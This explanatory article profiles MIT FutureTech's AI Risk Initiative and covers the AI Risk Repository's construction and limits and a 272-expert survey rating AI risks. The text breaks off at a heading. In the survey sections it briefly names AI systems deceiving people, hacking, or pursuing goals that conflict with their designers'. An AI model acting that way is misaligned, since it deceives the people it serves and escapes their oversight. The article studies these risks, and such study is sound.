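# Peter Slattery and Neil Thompson's work on AI risk at MIT FutureTech

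## How did Peter Slattery come to work under Neil Thompson, and why does a computing research group study AI risk?

Peter Slattery, a behavioural researcher, and Neil Thompson, who trained in economics and computer science, both work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Thompson directs MIT FutureTech, a group of computer scientists, economists and engineers that studies progress in computing and artificial intelligence (AI) and its effects. Slattery works in FutureTech's MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues the ways AI could cause harm, from discrimination and fraud to new weapons, and tries to establish which deserve attention first. The initiative's work includes the AI Risk Repository, a public database of risks taken from published frameworks, and a survey in which 272 experts rated 24 of those risks, reported in Saeri, Graham and colleagues' *Prioritization of Risks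 from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

According to its *About Us* page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative exists because research on AI risk is scattered across academic papers, technical reports and overlapping frameworks, which makes it hard for decision-makers to see the whole field or compare possible responses. Solving that problem means sorting and summarising other people's work, whereas FutureTech made its name by measuring how fast computers and algorithms improve. The two kinds of work came together only after Slattery arrived from Australia in about 2023.

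### Two careers

Thompson holds a doctorate in business and public policy and master's degrees in computer science and statistics from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in economics from the London School of Economics. According to his staff profile at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Neil Thompson*, he worked for the consultancy Bain, the World Bank, the United Nations and the Canadian Parliament before becoming an assistant professor of innovation and strategy at MIT's business school. He founded FutureTech in 2019, and by 2026 the group had attracted more than $25 million and had more than 110 researchers. His best-known papers are about the limits of growth in computing. One is about what will make computers faster after Moore's law, the trend of the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Another, *The Computational Limits of Deep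 Learning*, covers the computing power needed for further gains from neural networks.

Slattery studied applied psychology and then information systems, the study of how people and organisations use computing. In 2016 he received a doctorate in information systems from the University of New South Wales for a thesis on how websites encourage volunteering and philanthropy. In late 2017 he joined BehaviourWorks Australia, a research enterprise at Monash University that applies behavioural science to practical problems. He started out inside two state government offices, working mostly on environmental behaviour. On his LinkedIn profile, he says he learned a lot about how governments make policy, and also that he lacked the "patience and project management skills" to thrive there.

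His next work at Monash looks much more like his later work at MIT. From late 2018 he concentrated on rapid research synthesis, which means summarising a body of studies quickly enough for someone to act on the summary. In early 2020 he started a survey of how people were responding to Covid-19. The survey ran for 21 waves over 15 months, funded mostly by the government of Victoria, and collected more than 50,000 responses from over 40 countries, with the great majority from Australia. The team sent policymakers a report after each wave. From late 2021 he worked mainly on communicating research. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also mainly produces reviews, repeated surveys and reports for officials.

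Slattery had two other relevant Australian connections. He co-founded Ready Research, a volunteer group that produces evidence-based recommendations for people working on serious social problems. The Covid survey began as a project of READI, apparently an earlier name for the same group. He also spent ten months as a research fellow at the University of Queensland, developing a course on skills for doing good. Much of MIT's risk team now comes from that university. The team therefore probably grew more out of an Australian network of behavioural researchers than out of FutureTech's existing staff, though none of its members seems to have published an account of how it formed.

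Alongside these jobs, Slattery was an organiser in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources and has long taken an interest in the dangers of advanced AI. In March 2023 he posted a series on its online forum about AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such dangers. A short version, *Please help me sense-check my assumptions* (2023), sets out five linked assumptions. AI safety lacks people and coordination, so it needs more organisers who can recruit and support contributors. Would-be organisers hold back because nobody can tell them what most needs doing. The field needs a shared understanding of its situation to reduce that uncertainty, and it needs a shared language first. Slattery argued that inconsistent vocabulary makes it hard even to survey the community about its goals and priorities.

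Slattery's 2023 post asked for career advice and was about the people in AI safety, not the hazards, so it does not seem to have been a plan for the Repository. He offered vouchers of up to $200 to as many as ten readers who gave him useful feedback. The post's point about vocabulary does resemble the purpose of the Repository, which has since given AI risks a common set of names and definitions. The abstract of the Repository paper on the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's list for May 2026 begins with the problem that researchers, policymakers and companies lack shared terminology for AI risks. The later expert survey also depended on shared vocabulary, since its panel had to rate risks that were already defined.

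### From visitor to research scientist

Slattery seems to have joined FutureTech in the middle of 2023, a few months after that post. An undated copy of his LinkedIn profile lists one year and ten months at the group, which suggests he started in about July 2023 if the copy dates from April 2025. If it dates from November 2025, he would have started in early 2024, but by December 2023 he was already advertising FutureTech's vacancies and writing of "our work". The earlier date also fits his research fellowship at Monash, which began in late 2017 and lasted five years and seven months, so would have ended around the middle of 2023.

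Slattery was an affiliate researcher for about two months, a visiting researcher for six and an affiliate again for seven before he joined the group's staff as a researcher. TechCrunch's August 2024 report on the Repository still described him as a research affiliate, according to MIT News. In December 2025, MIT CSAIL's staff page *Peter Slattery* listed him as a postdoctoral associate (CSAIL is MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, one of FutureTech's two homes). The current version of the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Peter Slattery* lists him as a research scientist.

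It is unclear who approached whom. Neither MIT's profiles of the two men nor Slattery's own account of his career covers this.

There is better evidence about his first work there, which was not mainly on risk. An early version of his profile at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, *Peter Slattery*, dates from his time as a visitor. It lists his tasks as research operations and the social and behavioural factors that help or hinder the adoption of AI, and mentions developing AI safely only as an interest. His LinkedIn entry for the same period does list the risks of AI, their importance and how organisations respond to them, but it closely matches the wording of his current MIT profile and may have been rewritten later. His activity on the effective altruism forum fits the early profile better. In October 2023 he asked readers there to recommend project management software for research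 labs, and over the following year or so he advertised FutureTech jobs in operations, project management and design. Most likely, he came as a generalist who already cared about AI safety, and the risk programme grew up around him and his collaborators during his first year.

### What FutureTech studies

According to MIT FutureTech's *About* page, the group aims to identify the main economic and technical trends that drive progress in computing and AI, and to find out how those trends support science and prosperity. Risk is not part of the statement of purpose or the mission statement that follows it.

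The group's recent output fits that description fairly well. Thompson's profile at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy lists eight publications from March to June 2026. Two of them, the expert survey and the Repository paper, are about risk. Three are about automation and jobs, including one that concludes that AI will displace a substantial number of workers, but gradually. One tracks two decades of progress in Nvidia's data-centre chips. Another introduces a training method that improves the reasoning of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, so the group does a little to advance the technology as well as measure it.

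The eighth shows how FutureTech approaches progress. Thompson, Matthias Mertens and their co-authors ask whether the leading developers of language models have a "secret sauce" or simply spend more on computing power. They use data on 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and fit what researchers call a scaling law, a statistical relation between the computation that goes into training a model and how well the model performs. They add separate terms for the release date and for the developer. In simplified form:

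*score = constant + b × log₁₀(training compute) + release-date effect + developer effect*

The release-date term captures improvements that the whole industry picks up at about the same time. The developer term captures whatever one company does better or worse than its rivals with the same computing power at the same date. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a test score, and companies A and B release models in the same month, but A used 100 times as much compute. That is two tenfold increases, so compute alone should put A 20 points ahead. If A leads by 26 points, and the same six-point surplus appears across the two companies' other models, that surplus is A's secret sauce.

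Work like this bears on risk, at least in principle. If compute accounts for most of the lead, dangerous abilities should appear first at the few companies that can afford the largest training runs, and a government could get some warning by tracking large chip purchases. A government would learn less from those purchases if private methods account for the lead, and a smaller company with a good idea might develop dangerous abilities unnoticed.

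### How well does the risk work fit?

Slattery made the general version of this argument within months of arriving. In *Positions at MITFutureTech* (2023), a hiring notice on the effective altruism forum, he wrote that the group's work on progress in computing and AI was "highly relevant to understanding and mitigating the risks of AI". But the four projects he advertised were economics research, not studies of risk. They dealt with the effect of growing AI models on what firms can automate, the bottlenecks that might slow AI's contribution to growth, the automation of business processes, and the effect of better information technology on productivity. A successful applicant might still have learned things useful to someone worried about AI.

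MIT FutureTech later advertised, in or after 2024, for a postdoctoral researcher in a new group on the fundamentals of AI. One of the questions for the post was whether one can predict if a system is "safe" before training it. This question is the most natural link between the group's older work on computing and its newer work on AI risk. Researchers already use scaling laws to forecast how capable a model will be before training it, and the advert raises the possibility of doing the same for safety. If that worked, a developer could decide against building a dangerous system. The advert also lists the risks of AI, and how to mitigate them, among the questions that the whole group tries to answer, which is a broader description of FutureTech than the one in its mission statement.

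The AI Risk Initiative instead draws its methods, and many of its people, from the social sciences. Slattery and three others on its eight-person core team have degrees in psychology. For the 2023 posts, FutureTech wanted candidates with a doctorate in economics or a related field, statistical training and knowledge of a modern programming language. For the risk programme, MIT FutureTech's *Senior Researcher* listing requires publications in an applied social science or relevant field and a record of conducting systematic reviews and surveys. In a systematic review, researchers search the literature by fixed rules and code what they find, so that someone else could repeat the process.

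The risk studies also don't appear to draw on FutureTech's data about progress. The Repository takes its risks from other people's documents. For the expert survey, Saeri and colleagues took their list of 24 risks from the Repository and based their scale of harm on a framework from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and on work by Simon Mylius, an engineer on the risk team. The experts supplied the ratings themselves. They had to judge how much harm AI might do between 2025 and 2030, which depends heavily on how capable AI becomes in those years, and the group that ran the survey estimates such trends. Leaving out FutureTech's forecasts seems like a missed opportunity, because they could have given the experts a common starting point, but including them might have pulled the experts' independent judgements towards the organisers' view.

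The two sides share some people. Hans Gundlach, a research assistant at CSAIL who worked with Thompson on the training method for language models, is also one of the survey's many authors. But the link still seems loose, judging by the programme for the group's annual conference in October 2026, on predicting AI's future. One of the four sessions was on future risks and benefits, and its four speakers all came from outside FutureTech. Thompson was scheduled to present the group's own forecast in a different session, and he was the only member of the risk team on the list of speakers.

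There are sound scientific reasons to study AI risk inside a computing group, but the Initiative has made little use of that connection so far. FutureTech demonstrably gives the Initiative a supervisor who raises money, the MIT name, and a place among researchers who already advise governments and companies on AI.

### Who does what

Most of the Initiative's outputs have several authors, and the expert survey has a very long author list, so it is easy to credit Slattery or Thompson with work that others did. The survey's contribution statement is the best guide. It uses CRediT, a standard vocabulary for recording what each author of a journal paper did. The table shows these contributions alongside the positions listed on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's team page for the five people whom Saeri and colleagues name as the core research team.

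| Person | Post in the Initiative | Contribution to the expert survey |
|---|---|---|
| Neil Thompson | Supervising principal investigator | Conception, supervision, raising funds |
| Alexander Saeri | Project director | Conception, project administration, investigation, data curation, editing |
| Peter Slattery | Engagement lead | Conception, investigation, methodology, editing |
| Michael Noetel | Senior researcher | Methodology, statistical analysis, first draft, figures, data curation, validation, project administration |
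| Jess Graham | Researcher | Software, statistical analysis, data curation, investigation, project administration, editing |

Thompson helped to conceive the survey, supervised it and obtained its funding. Slattery helped to conceive and design it. Noetel wrote the first draft, ran the statistics with Graham, and is the corresponding author, with a University of Queensland address. Saeri, Noetel and Graham all hold joint posts at Queensland and FutureTech, which explains why the Initiative has "a slight preference" for recruits whose hours overlap with Australia's. The remaining authors, many of them members of the expert panel, contributed to the investigation and commented on the text.

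Descriptions of Slattery's position vary. On the Initiative's team page he is engagement lead and "helps to lead" the project under its project director, Saeri. On his current MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy profile he "leads the AI Risk Repository project". In the OECD's *Peter Slattery*, a page for its expert group on AI incidents, he "works on" the Initiative, while the notes to the Behavioral Design Podcast's *State of AI Risk with Peter Slattery* (2025) describe him as spearheading the Repository. Part of the disagreement arises because the Repository is a single database, while the Initiative is the wider programme that also tracks incidents, laws and safeguards. Slattery can lead the first while Saeri directs the second. Slattery seems to have considerable day-to-day authority, since the senior researcher whom MIT FutureTech sought would report to Thompson but receive daily supervision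 and guidance from Slattery and other members of the team. Thompson's role has changed less. He was "project supervisor" in an older staff list, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Team*, and his newer title describes much the same job.

### Who pays

MIT FutureTech lists its supporters as Open Philanthropy, the US National Science Foundation, Accenture, IBM, an AI programme that MIT runs with the US Air Force, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre. Its job adverts also list Microsoft. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, is the most relevant to why a computing group took up risk. In December 2023 Slattery wrote that FutureTech was among the foundation's ten largest grantees in global catastrophic risk and AI governance. Every project in that notice was about automation or productivity, and the Repository was not released until eight months later. A large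 funder concerned with catastrophe therefore already considered the group's computing research worth funding, and a programme on risk would have been an easy next step. There is no public record of whether the foundation asked for one.

A different sponsor, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, paid for the expert survey and reviewed its design but, according to Saeri and colleagues, had no influence on how they collected, analysed, interpreted or reported the data. The five core researchers declare no competing interests. The Initiative's position is less secure than its list of sponsors might suggest, because the senior researcher's post depends on grants and runs for one year, with renewal if funding continues.

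## What is the AI Risk Repository, and what can it not say about priorities?

The AI Risk Repository, the first of the Initiative's databases, consists of a spreadsheet of risks and two schemes for sorting them. The team released it in August 2024. In March 2026, the journal *Patterns* published a paper on a version more than twice as large. Slattery is the first of the paper's ten authors. He wrote the first draft with Saeri and Noetel, and collected and analysed the data with Saeri, Graham and Emily Grundy. Thompson helped conceive, administer and supervise the project. Coefficient Giving funded the project and had no role in the research.

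### One word, several risks

People who write about AI risk often use one word for different problems, or different words for the same problem. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, give the example of "privacy", which some writers use for the risk that a model might leak personal details from its training data and others use for the risk of government surveillance. A company that fixed the leaks could say it had dealt with privacy even if it had done nothing about surveillance.

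The confusion also makes it hard to see what a developer's safety plan omits, because there is no agreed list of risks to compare it with. Slattery and colleagues suggest that plans from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover only a few of the risks.

### How the team built the database

The team registered its plan in April 2024, before it started searching. It wanted documents that propose a general classification of AI risks, so it excluded those about a single industry, place or tool. It also excluded documents that weren't in English. After registering the plan, it added exclusions for documents about only one category of risk and for those about the sources of risk or how to assess it. This is a small departure from good practice, because researchers register plans partly to stop themselves from changing the rules once they have seen the results, but the team disclosed the change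 in the paper.

On 4 April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a large index of academic publications, and seven servers that host papers before peer review. These searches, along with citation searches and experts' suggestions, produced 17,288 records. Two authors screened titles and abstracts using ASReview, software that learns from reviewers' choices and shows them likely matches first. They stopped after 7,945 records, when the software was no longer finding relevant ones, and did not screen the other 9,343.

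That shortcut nearly failed. The team had picked four key papers that any good search should find, and the software's first model ranked one of them several thousand places down the queue. A second model ranked it in the top two. The check worked, but it could only detect a badly ranked paper if the team already knew about that paper.

The team read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Of these, 21 came from the database search, 13 from following citations and nine from experts, which suggests that keywords alone are a poor way to find this literature. The team has since relied on recommendations, and by December 2025 it had considered 122 more documents and accepted 31.

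Five authors then copied each document's categories and subcategories of risk into the spreadsheet, keeping the original wording where they could. Each entry includes the source's title and authors, a quotation and a page number, so a user can check it against the source.

The team sorted the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, in which researchers choose an existing classification, try to fit everything into it, change it where entries don't fit, and repeat until it works. They found that some documents classify how a risk comes about and others classify the resulting harm. One scheme could not hold both, so they made two. The Causal taxonomy started from a 2016 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The Domain taxonomy started from a 2022 list of six areas of language-model risk by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. The entries that did not fit that list were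 mostly about failures of AI systems, attacks on them, and competition or weak governance.

### One entry under both taxonomies

The Causal taxonomy consists of three questions:

- **Entity:** does a human or an AI system cause the risk?
- **Intent:** is the harm an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal?
- **Timing:** does the risk occur before or after deployment, when the system goes into use?

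Each question also has the answer "Other", for entries that are unclear or fit both options.

One entry in *The AI Risk Repository* is a warning that the software toolchain behind a large language model (LLM) "is complex and could bring threats to the developed LLM". Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) code its entity as "Other" because the sentence identifies neither a person nor an AI system as the cause. The remaining codes can be inferred from the definitions. Intent should also be "Other", since nothing in the sentence indicates whether anyone means harm. Timing is harder to code because developers use the toolchain before deployment, but the damage might come later. A coder who sticks to the wording would probably choose "Other" again. The entry fits the privacy and security domain, because the definition of that domain's subdomain on security vulnerabilities and attacks mentions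 toolchains by name.

A security engineer would probably guess that the warning is about a human attacker who tampers with the software on purpose. The coders avoid such guesses, so their codes describe what the source's author wrote, which may be less than the author meant.

The table shows the seven domains, with figures from the August 2024 version. The percentages of risks add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

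| Domain | Examples | Share of risks | Share of frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; unreliable systems | 24% | 76% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Concentrated power; worse jobs; energy use | 18% | 73% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair treatment; hateful content | 16% | 71% |
| Privacy and security | Leaked data; attacks on AI systems | 14% | 68% |
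| Malicious actors and misuse | Propaganda; cyberattacks; weapons; fraud | 14% | 68% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance; loss of autonomy | 8% | 41% |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared reality | 7% | 44% |

### Why the totals differ

The Repository has grown from 777 risks in 43 frameworks to 1,725 in 74. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), the team added 13 frameworks in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. The April version had 1,612 risks and a 24th subdomain, for risks that arise when several AI systems interact.

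Old totals remain online alongside new ones. The public abstract of *The AI Risk Repository* (2024) still gives 777, although the revised paper gives 1,612. The December 2025 announcement gives "over 1,700" near the top and "over 1,600" further down. The rounded additions in the version history add up to about 1,870, so they don't resolve the discrepancy.

These totals count entries rather than separate dangers. An entry is one category or subcategory in one framework, so if ten frameworks list leaks of personal data, the database gains at least ten entries. The 2026 paper refers at one point to "1,725 distinct risks", which is misleading. The team discarded 87 entries from the causal coding because they were not risks, including one that consisted only of "governance - regulation". It could code 86% of entries by cause and 87% by domain.

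### What the frameworks cover

In the 2026 version, 42% of the coded risks are attributed to AI systems and 38% to human decisions, with the rest unclear or due to both. Intentional and unintentional risks make up 35% each. Most of the risks (62%) occur after deployment, and only 13% occur before it. Slattery and colleagues worry that this imbalance could distract people from dangers during development, but they say the right balance depends on evidence about how frequent and severe the risks are, which their review did not collect.

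The most useful finding is that the average framework includes only eight of the 24 subdomains, with a range from one to 20. More than 75% of frameworks include something on system safety, and more than 75% include socioeconomic or environmental harm. Only 7% mention risks from interacting AI systems, and 3% (two documents) mention the welfare of AI systems. A company that used one framework as its checklist would usually miss about two-thirds of the subdomains. Some of the gaps are reasonable, since a framework written for language models doesn't need to cover every kind of AI, but the company would still need to know about them.

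### Why a count is not a ranking

The percentages in the table above show how much framework writers have discussed each subject, with system safety at the top and misinformation at the bottom. They don't rank the subjects by priority, which depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be.

Suppose 60 frameworks list a fault that costs $10 million a year, and two list a disaster with a 1% chance each year of costing $100 billion. The disaster's expected cost is $1 billion a year, 100 times that of the fault, but it has only one-thirtieth as many mentions.

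The Repository has neither of the numbers needed for this calculation. It defines a risk as "the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence" linked to AI, which covers both trivial and catastrophic events. Of the 65 documents in the April 2025 version, only eight explicitly defined risk, and six of those combined likelihood with the size of the harm. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they could not capture likelihood, severity or how risks interact.

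The counts are flawed even as a measure of attention. Weidinger and colleagues have three related taxonomies in the database, so a risk that appears in all of them is counted three times. A writer who splits fraud into six types adds more entries than one who mentions it once. New risks start with counts near zero, however important they are. Between 2024 and 2026, the team added 31 documents and expanded its definition of "Other" to include risks that arise from humans and AI together. The share of risks attributed to AI systems fell from 51% to 42% over the same period, probably not because AI became less dangerous.

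Slattery and colleagues sometimes overlook this themselves. They write that the Repository reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable, but a list of risks cannot show that any of them is manageable. They also suggest that regulators use training requirements for risks caused by people and technical standards for those caused by AI. Matching the remedy to the cause makes sense, but the percentages they quote with this suggestion don't show how much effort each remedy deserves.

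### Coders' judgement and a critic's doubt

One person coded each entry and discussed it with the team where necessary. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository (2025) report on the December 2024 update, a single author has extracted and coded all additions since the second version. The paper reports high agreement between reviewers, but only about which documents to include. Nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would give the same entry the same code. This matters most where domains overlap, as with AI-generated disinformation, which fits both misinformation and malicious actors. The coder must choose one, so the low figure for misinformation partly reflects those choices.

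The Repository includes only dangers that general classifications in English mention. Slattery and colleagues advise people in narrow fields such as medical diagnostics to consider specialist taxonomies instead.

TechCrunch's *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024) raised a broader doubt about whether agreement on the risks would be enough to produce competent regulation. The team intended to do more than list risks. Thompson described the repository as a checklist for finding gaps in how organisations respond, according to ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks*. That is a sensible use, but telling a dangerous gap from a harmless one requires a separate judgement of importance, which the team tried to supply with the expert survey.

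### Tools built around the Repository

Simon Mylius developed and leads the AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to sort about 1,600 reports of real harm or near misses by the Repository's categories and by severity. The reports come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a separate organisation. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* warns that reporting is voluntary and that the team has spot-checked the sorting but not systematically validated it.

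The governance map applies the Domain taxonomy to more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents, most of them American, from an archive at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Mylius is also first author of the pilot, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), written with Slattery and colleagues, including two Georgetown researchers.

AI risks rank differently in each source. System safety has the most entries in the Repository, while malicious actors is the domain with the most incidents on the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, governance documents most often cover security vulnerabilities, and concentrated power and environmental harm are among the subjects they cover least. Yet each of those two subjects appeared in about a third of the frameworks in the 2024 Repository. Framework writers, people who report incidents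 and lawmakers evidently notice different things, and none of the three counts measures expected harm.

Saeri led the work on possible responses. In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) collected 831 measures from 13 frameworks, such as independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and releasing a system in stages. Their taxonomy sorts responses instead of risks, so it has its own four categories, covering oversight, technical safeguards, day-to-day operations and transparency. It has a similar weakness to the Repository, since a proposal for a measure is not evidence that the measure works. The MIT AI Risk Initiative seems well aware of both problems. Its guidance for AI assistants that use its website is to separate measures from evidence of effectiveness, and to use the expert survey to answer questions about which risks matter most.

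Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, used the Repository as a starting point for its own list of risks. Its head of AI, Ian Eisenberg, says that list is now part of a framework linking more than 80 risk scenarios to over 100 regulations and over 100 controls. His account is a testimonial on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's site, and he is thanked for feedback in the Repository's acknowledgements, so he is not a neutral source. But he describes a specific product that drew on the database, which is better evidence of use than the general praise in the testimonials around his.

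## Which AI risks did their panel of 272 experts put first?

The panel's top two risks were AI systems with dangerous capabilities and the use of AI by people for cyberattacks and weapons. On average, the experts gave each about a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody added further safeguards. The Repository lacks such estimates of likelihood and severity.

The two leading risks overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers harm that people cause on purpose with AI, such as by writing malware or designing a bioweapon. "Dangerous capabilities" covers harm from what a system can do, including deception and hacking, whether the cause is misuse, an accident or a system pursuing goals its designers didn't intend. Saeri and colleagues accept that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories.

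### Who answered, and how

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. Anonymity makes it harder for famous colleagues to sway the rest. In September 2025 the experts gave their first ratings and could add comments. In October and November they saw charts of the group's ratings, each other's comments and summaries of those comments. They could then revise their answers, and some did. One expert raised their rating of governments to "highly responsible" for AI that works worse for some groups of people, after "further reflection". Another kept unusually high ratings for false information but admitted that they might not match the consensus.

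The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them (79%) finished all three rounds. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included people from the Korean and British AI safety institutes and risk managers from large companies. Of those who gave their employer, 45% worked at universities, but only 12 people worked in government and nine at the companies that build the most advanced AI.

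The team invited 826 people directly or through referrals from participants, and 163 (20%) of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through a public self-nomination form or professional networks, for which the team could not track responses. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to complete a long survey about its dangers, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be more concerned than experts in general.

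Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. This was sensible, since few people understand both bioweapons and labour markets. But it may have added to the bias, because people often specialise in a danger that already worries them. It also made the groups of raters uneven, with 163 experts rating lack of transparency and 34 rating environmental harm.

### From 100 points to a probability

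For each risk, the experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, based on how likely each level was "to occur from" the risk between 2025 and 2030, in the wording of MIT FutureTech's data dashboard. They did this first for a business-as-usual scenario, in which existing practices continue with no further AI-specific safeguards, and then for a scenario with pragmatic mitigations, in which organisations and governments make reasonable, cost-effective efforts against AI risks.

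The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy. The table shows the levels for physical harm and financial loss.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
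| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

Suppose an expert, Ana, gives one risk 5 points for negligible harm, 15 for minor, 35 for substantial, 30 for severe and 15 for catastrophic. Her probability of catastrophe is the last number, 15%. Her mean severity weights each level by its points:

*(1 × 5 + 2 × 15 + 3 × 35 + 4 × 30 + 5 × 15) ÷ 100 = 3.35*

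Ben gives the same risk 0, 10, 45, 40 and 5 points. His mean severity is 3.40, slightly higher than Ana's, although he thinks a catastrophe is a third as likely. If Ana and Ben were the whole panel, the risk's mean severity would be about 3.38 and its average estimated chance of catastrophe would be 10%.

A few very worried experts can raise an average a lot. If nine experts put 5% on catastrophe and a tenth puts 60%, the average is 10.5%, about double what nine of the ten believe. This could matter for the panel's results, because Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about how many points to put on catastrophe.

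### The five most severe risks

The next table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual. Competitive dynamics means a race between developers or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. Power centralisation means that AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which the team calculated by repeatedly drawing random samples from the raters and recalculating the mean. The intervals measure how much the result depends on which experts took part, but not whether the experts are right.

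| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 7% |

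In the survey's best-known result, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. The exact count is uncertain because the interval for false information extends below 10%, and a slightly different panel might have put it below that level. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, and note that small changes to the severity scale could move a risk across it.

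The researchers warn against combining the 18 figures, according to MIT Sloan's press release *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%, but the panel never estimated that number. The risks overlap, so a single bioweapon attack could count under weapons, under dangerous capabilities and, if a rushed release made it possible, under competitive dynamics. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to other harms, such as races between developers.

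### How much safeguards would help

With pragmatic mitigations, mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points. The experts still gave five risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe: 12% each for dangerous capabilities, for weapons and cyberattacks, and for environmental harm, and 11% each for power centralisation and for inequality and unemployment. The chance for competitive dynamics fell by about ten percentage points, to 7%, and the chance for misalignment, the risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's, fell by eight points, to 9%.

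Saeri and colleagues suggest three reasons why the largest risks tended to fall furthest: they may be easier to reduce, work on them may already be under way, or they may have had more room to fall. The survey can't distinguish between these reasons, but room to fall is probably not the whole explanation, because power centralisation started higher than competitive dynamics and fell by only seven points.

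Environmental harm fell even less. The trade publication PPC Land puts it at 17% under business as usual, so safeguards cut the estimated risk by less than a third, compared with more than half for competitive dynamics. PPC Land is also the source for the table's 7% for false information, and its list of the experts' top concerns doesn't match the paper's, so both figures are somewhat uncertain. The experts apparently expect reasonable efforts to do more about a race between developers than about the energy and materials that AI uses. That is a little surprising, because slowing a race requires rivals to cooperate. One expert thought this would take only "a little bit of coordination", for example if developers jointly owned an insurance company and policed each other through it, but was less confident about races between countries.

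The scenario's vagueness makes all these figures hard to interpret. One expert might have imagined voluntary testing and another a strict licensing law. The team kept the description short because it feared details, such as a percentage of GDP, would anchor people on numbers they couldn't interpret. Six experts who tested the survey in advance took the phrase to mean realistic measures in the near term. The short description was defensible, but it means the 12% for dangerous capabilities is not a forecast for any particular policy.

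The format may have affected the answers too. One participant noticed that their estimate had moved by about five points between scenarios, and wondered how much of that came from a habit of choosing round numbers. A similar habit might help explain why every risk kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, since people dividing points among five boxes may put a few in the last one to be safe. One expert who thought a lack of transparency was not a meaningful risk in itself still gave it "a low, but nonzero, chance of harm".

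### The order depends on the question

The top five risks are within 0.05 points of each other on mean severity, and three of them tie at 3.49. Their probabilities of catastrophe differ more and put them in a different order. False information is near the top for severity but well behind on catastrophe, which suggests that its raters answered more like Ben than Ana and expected serious harm short of catastrophe. Environmental harm and misalignment aren't in the top five for severity, but the experts gave each about a 17% chance of catastrophe, which is higher than for false information.

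The team also asked all 272 experts to choose up to three risks, from the full list, that most concerned them over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and disinformation and influence (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and loss of consensus reality, the risk that AI-generated misinformation leaves people without shared facts, tied at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked 20th for severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have stood out more to them, or that the experts cared about things the severity scale didn't measure.

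The panel did not agree on a first priority. Just over a quarter of the experts put weapons and cyberattacks in their top three, about twice the 12.5% that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation still form a leading group. All three are in the top five for both severity and concern, and each has at least an 18% chance of catastrophe.

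Slattery offered an explanation for some of these results in an interview with Burnham for *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. He said that coding and hacking are among the areas where AI is improving fastest, and that most modern infrastructure depends on software. He called competitive dynamics "an instrumental risk that creates other risks".

### What counts as a catastrophe

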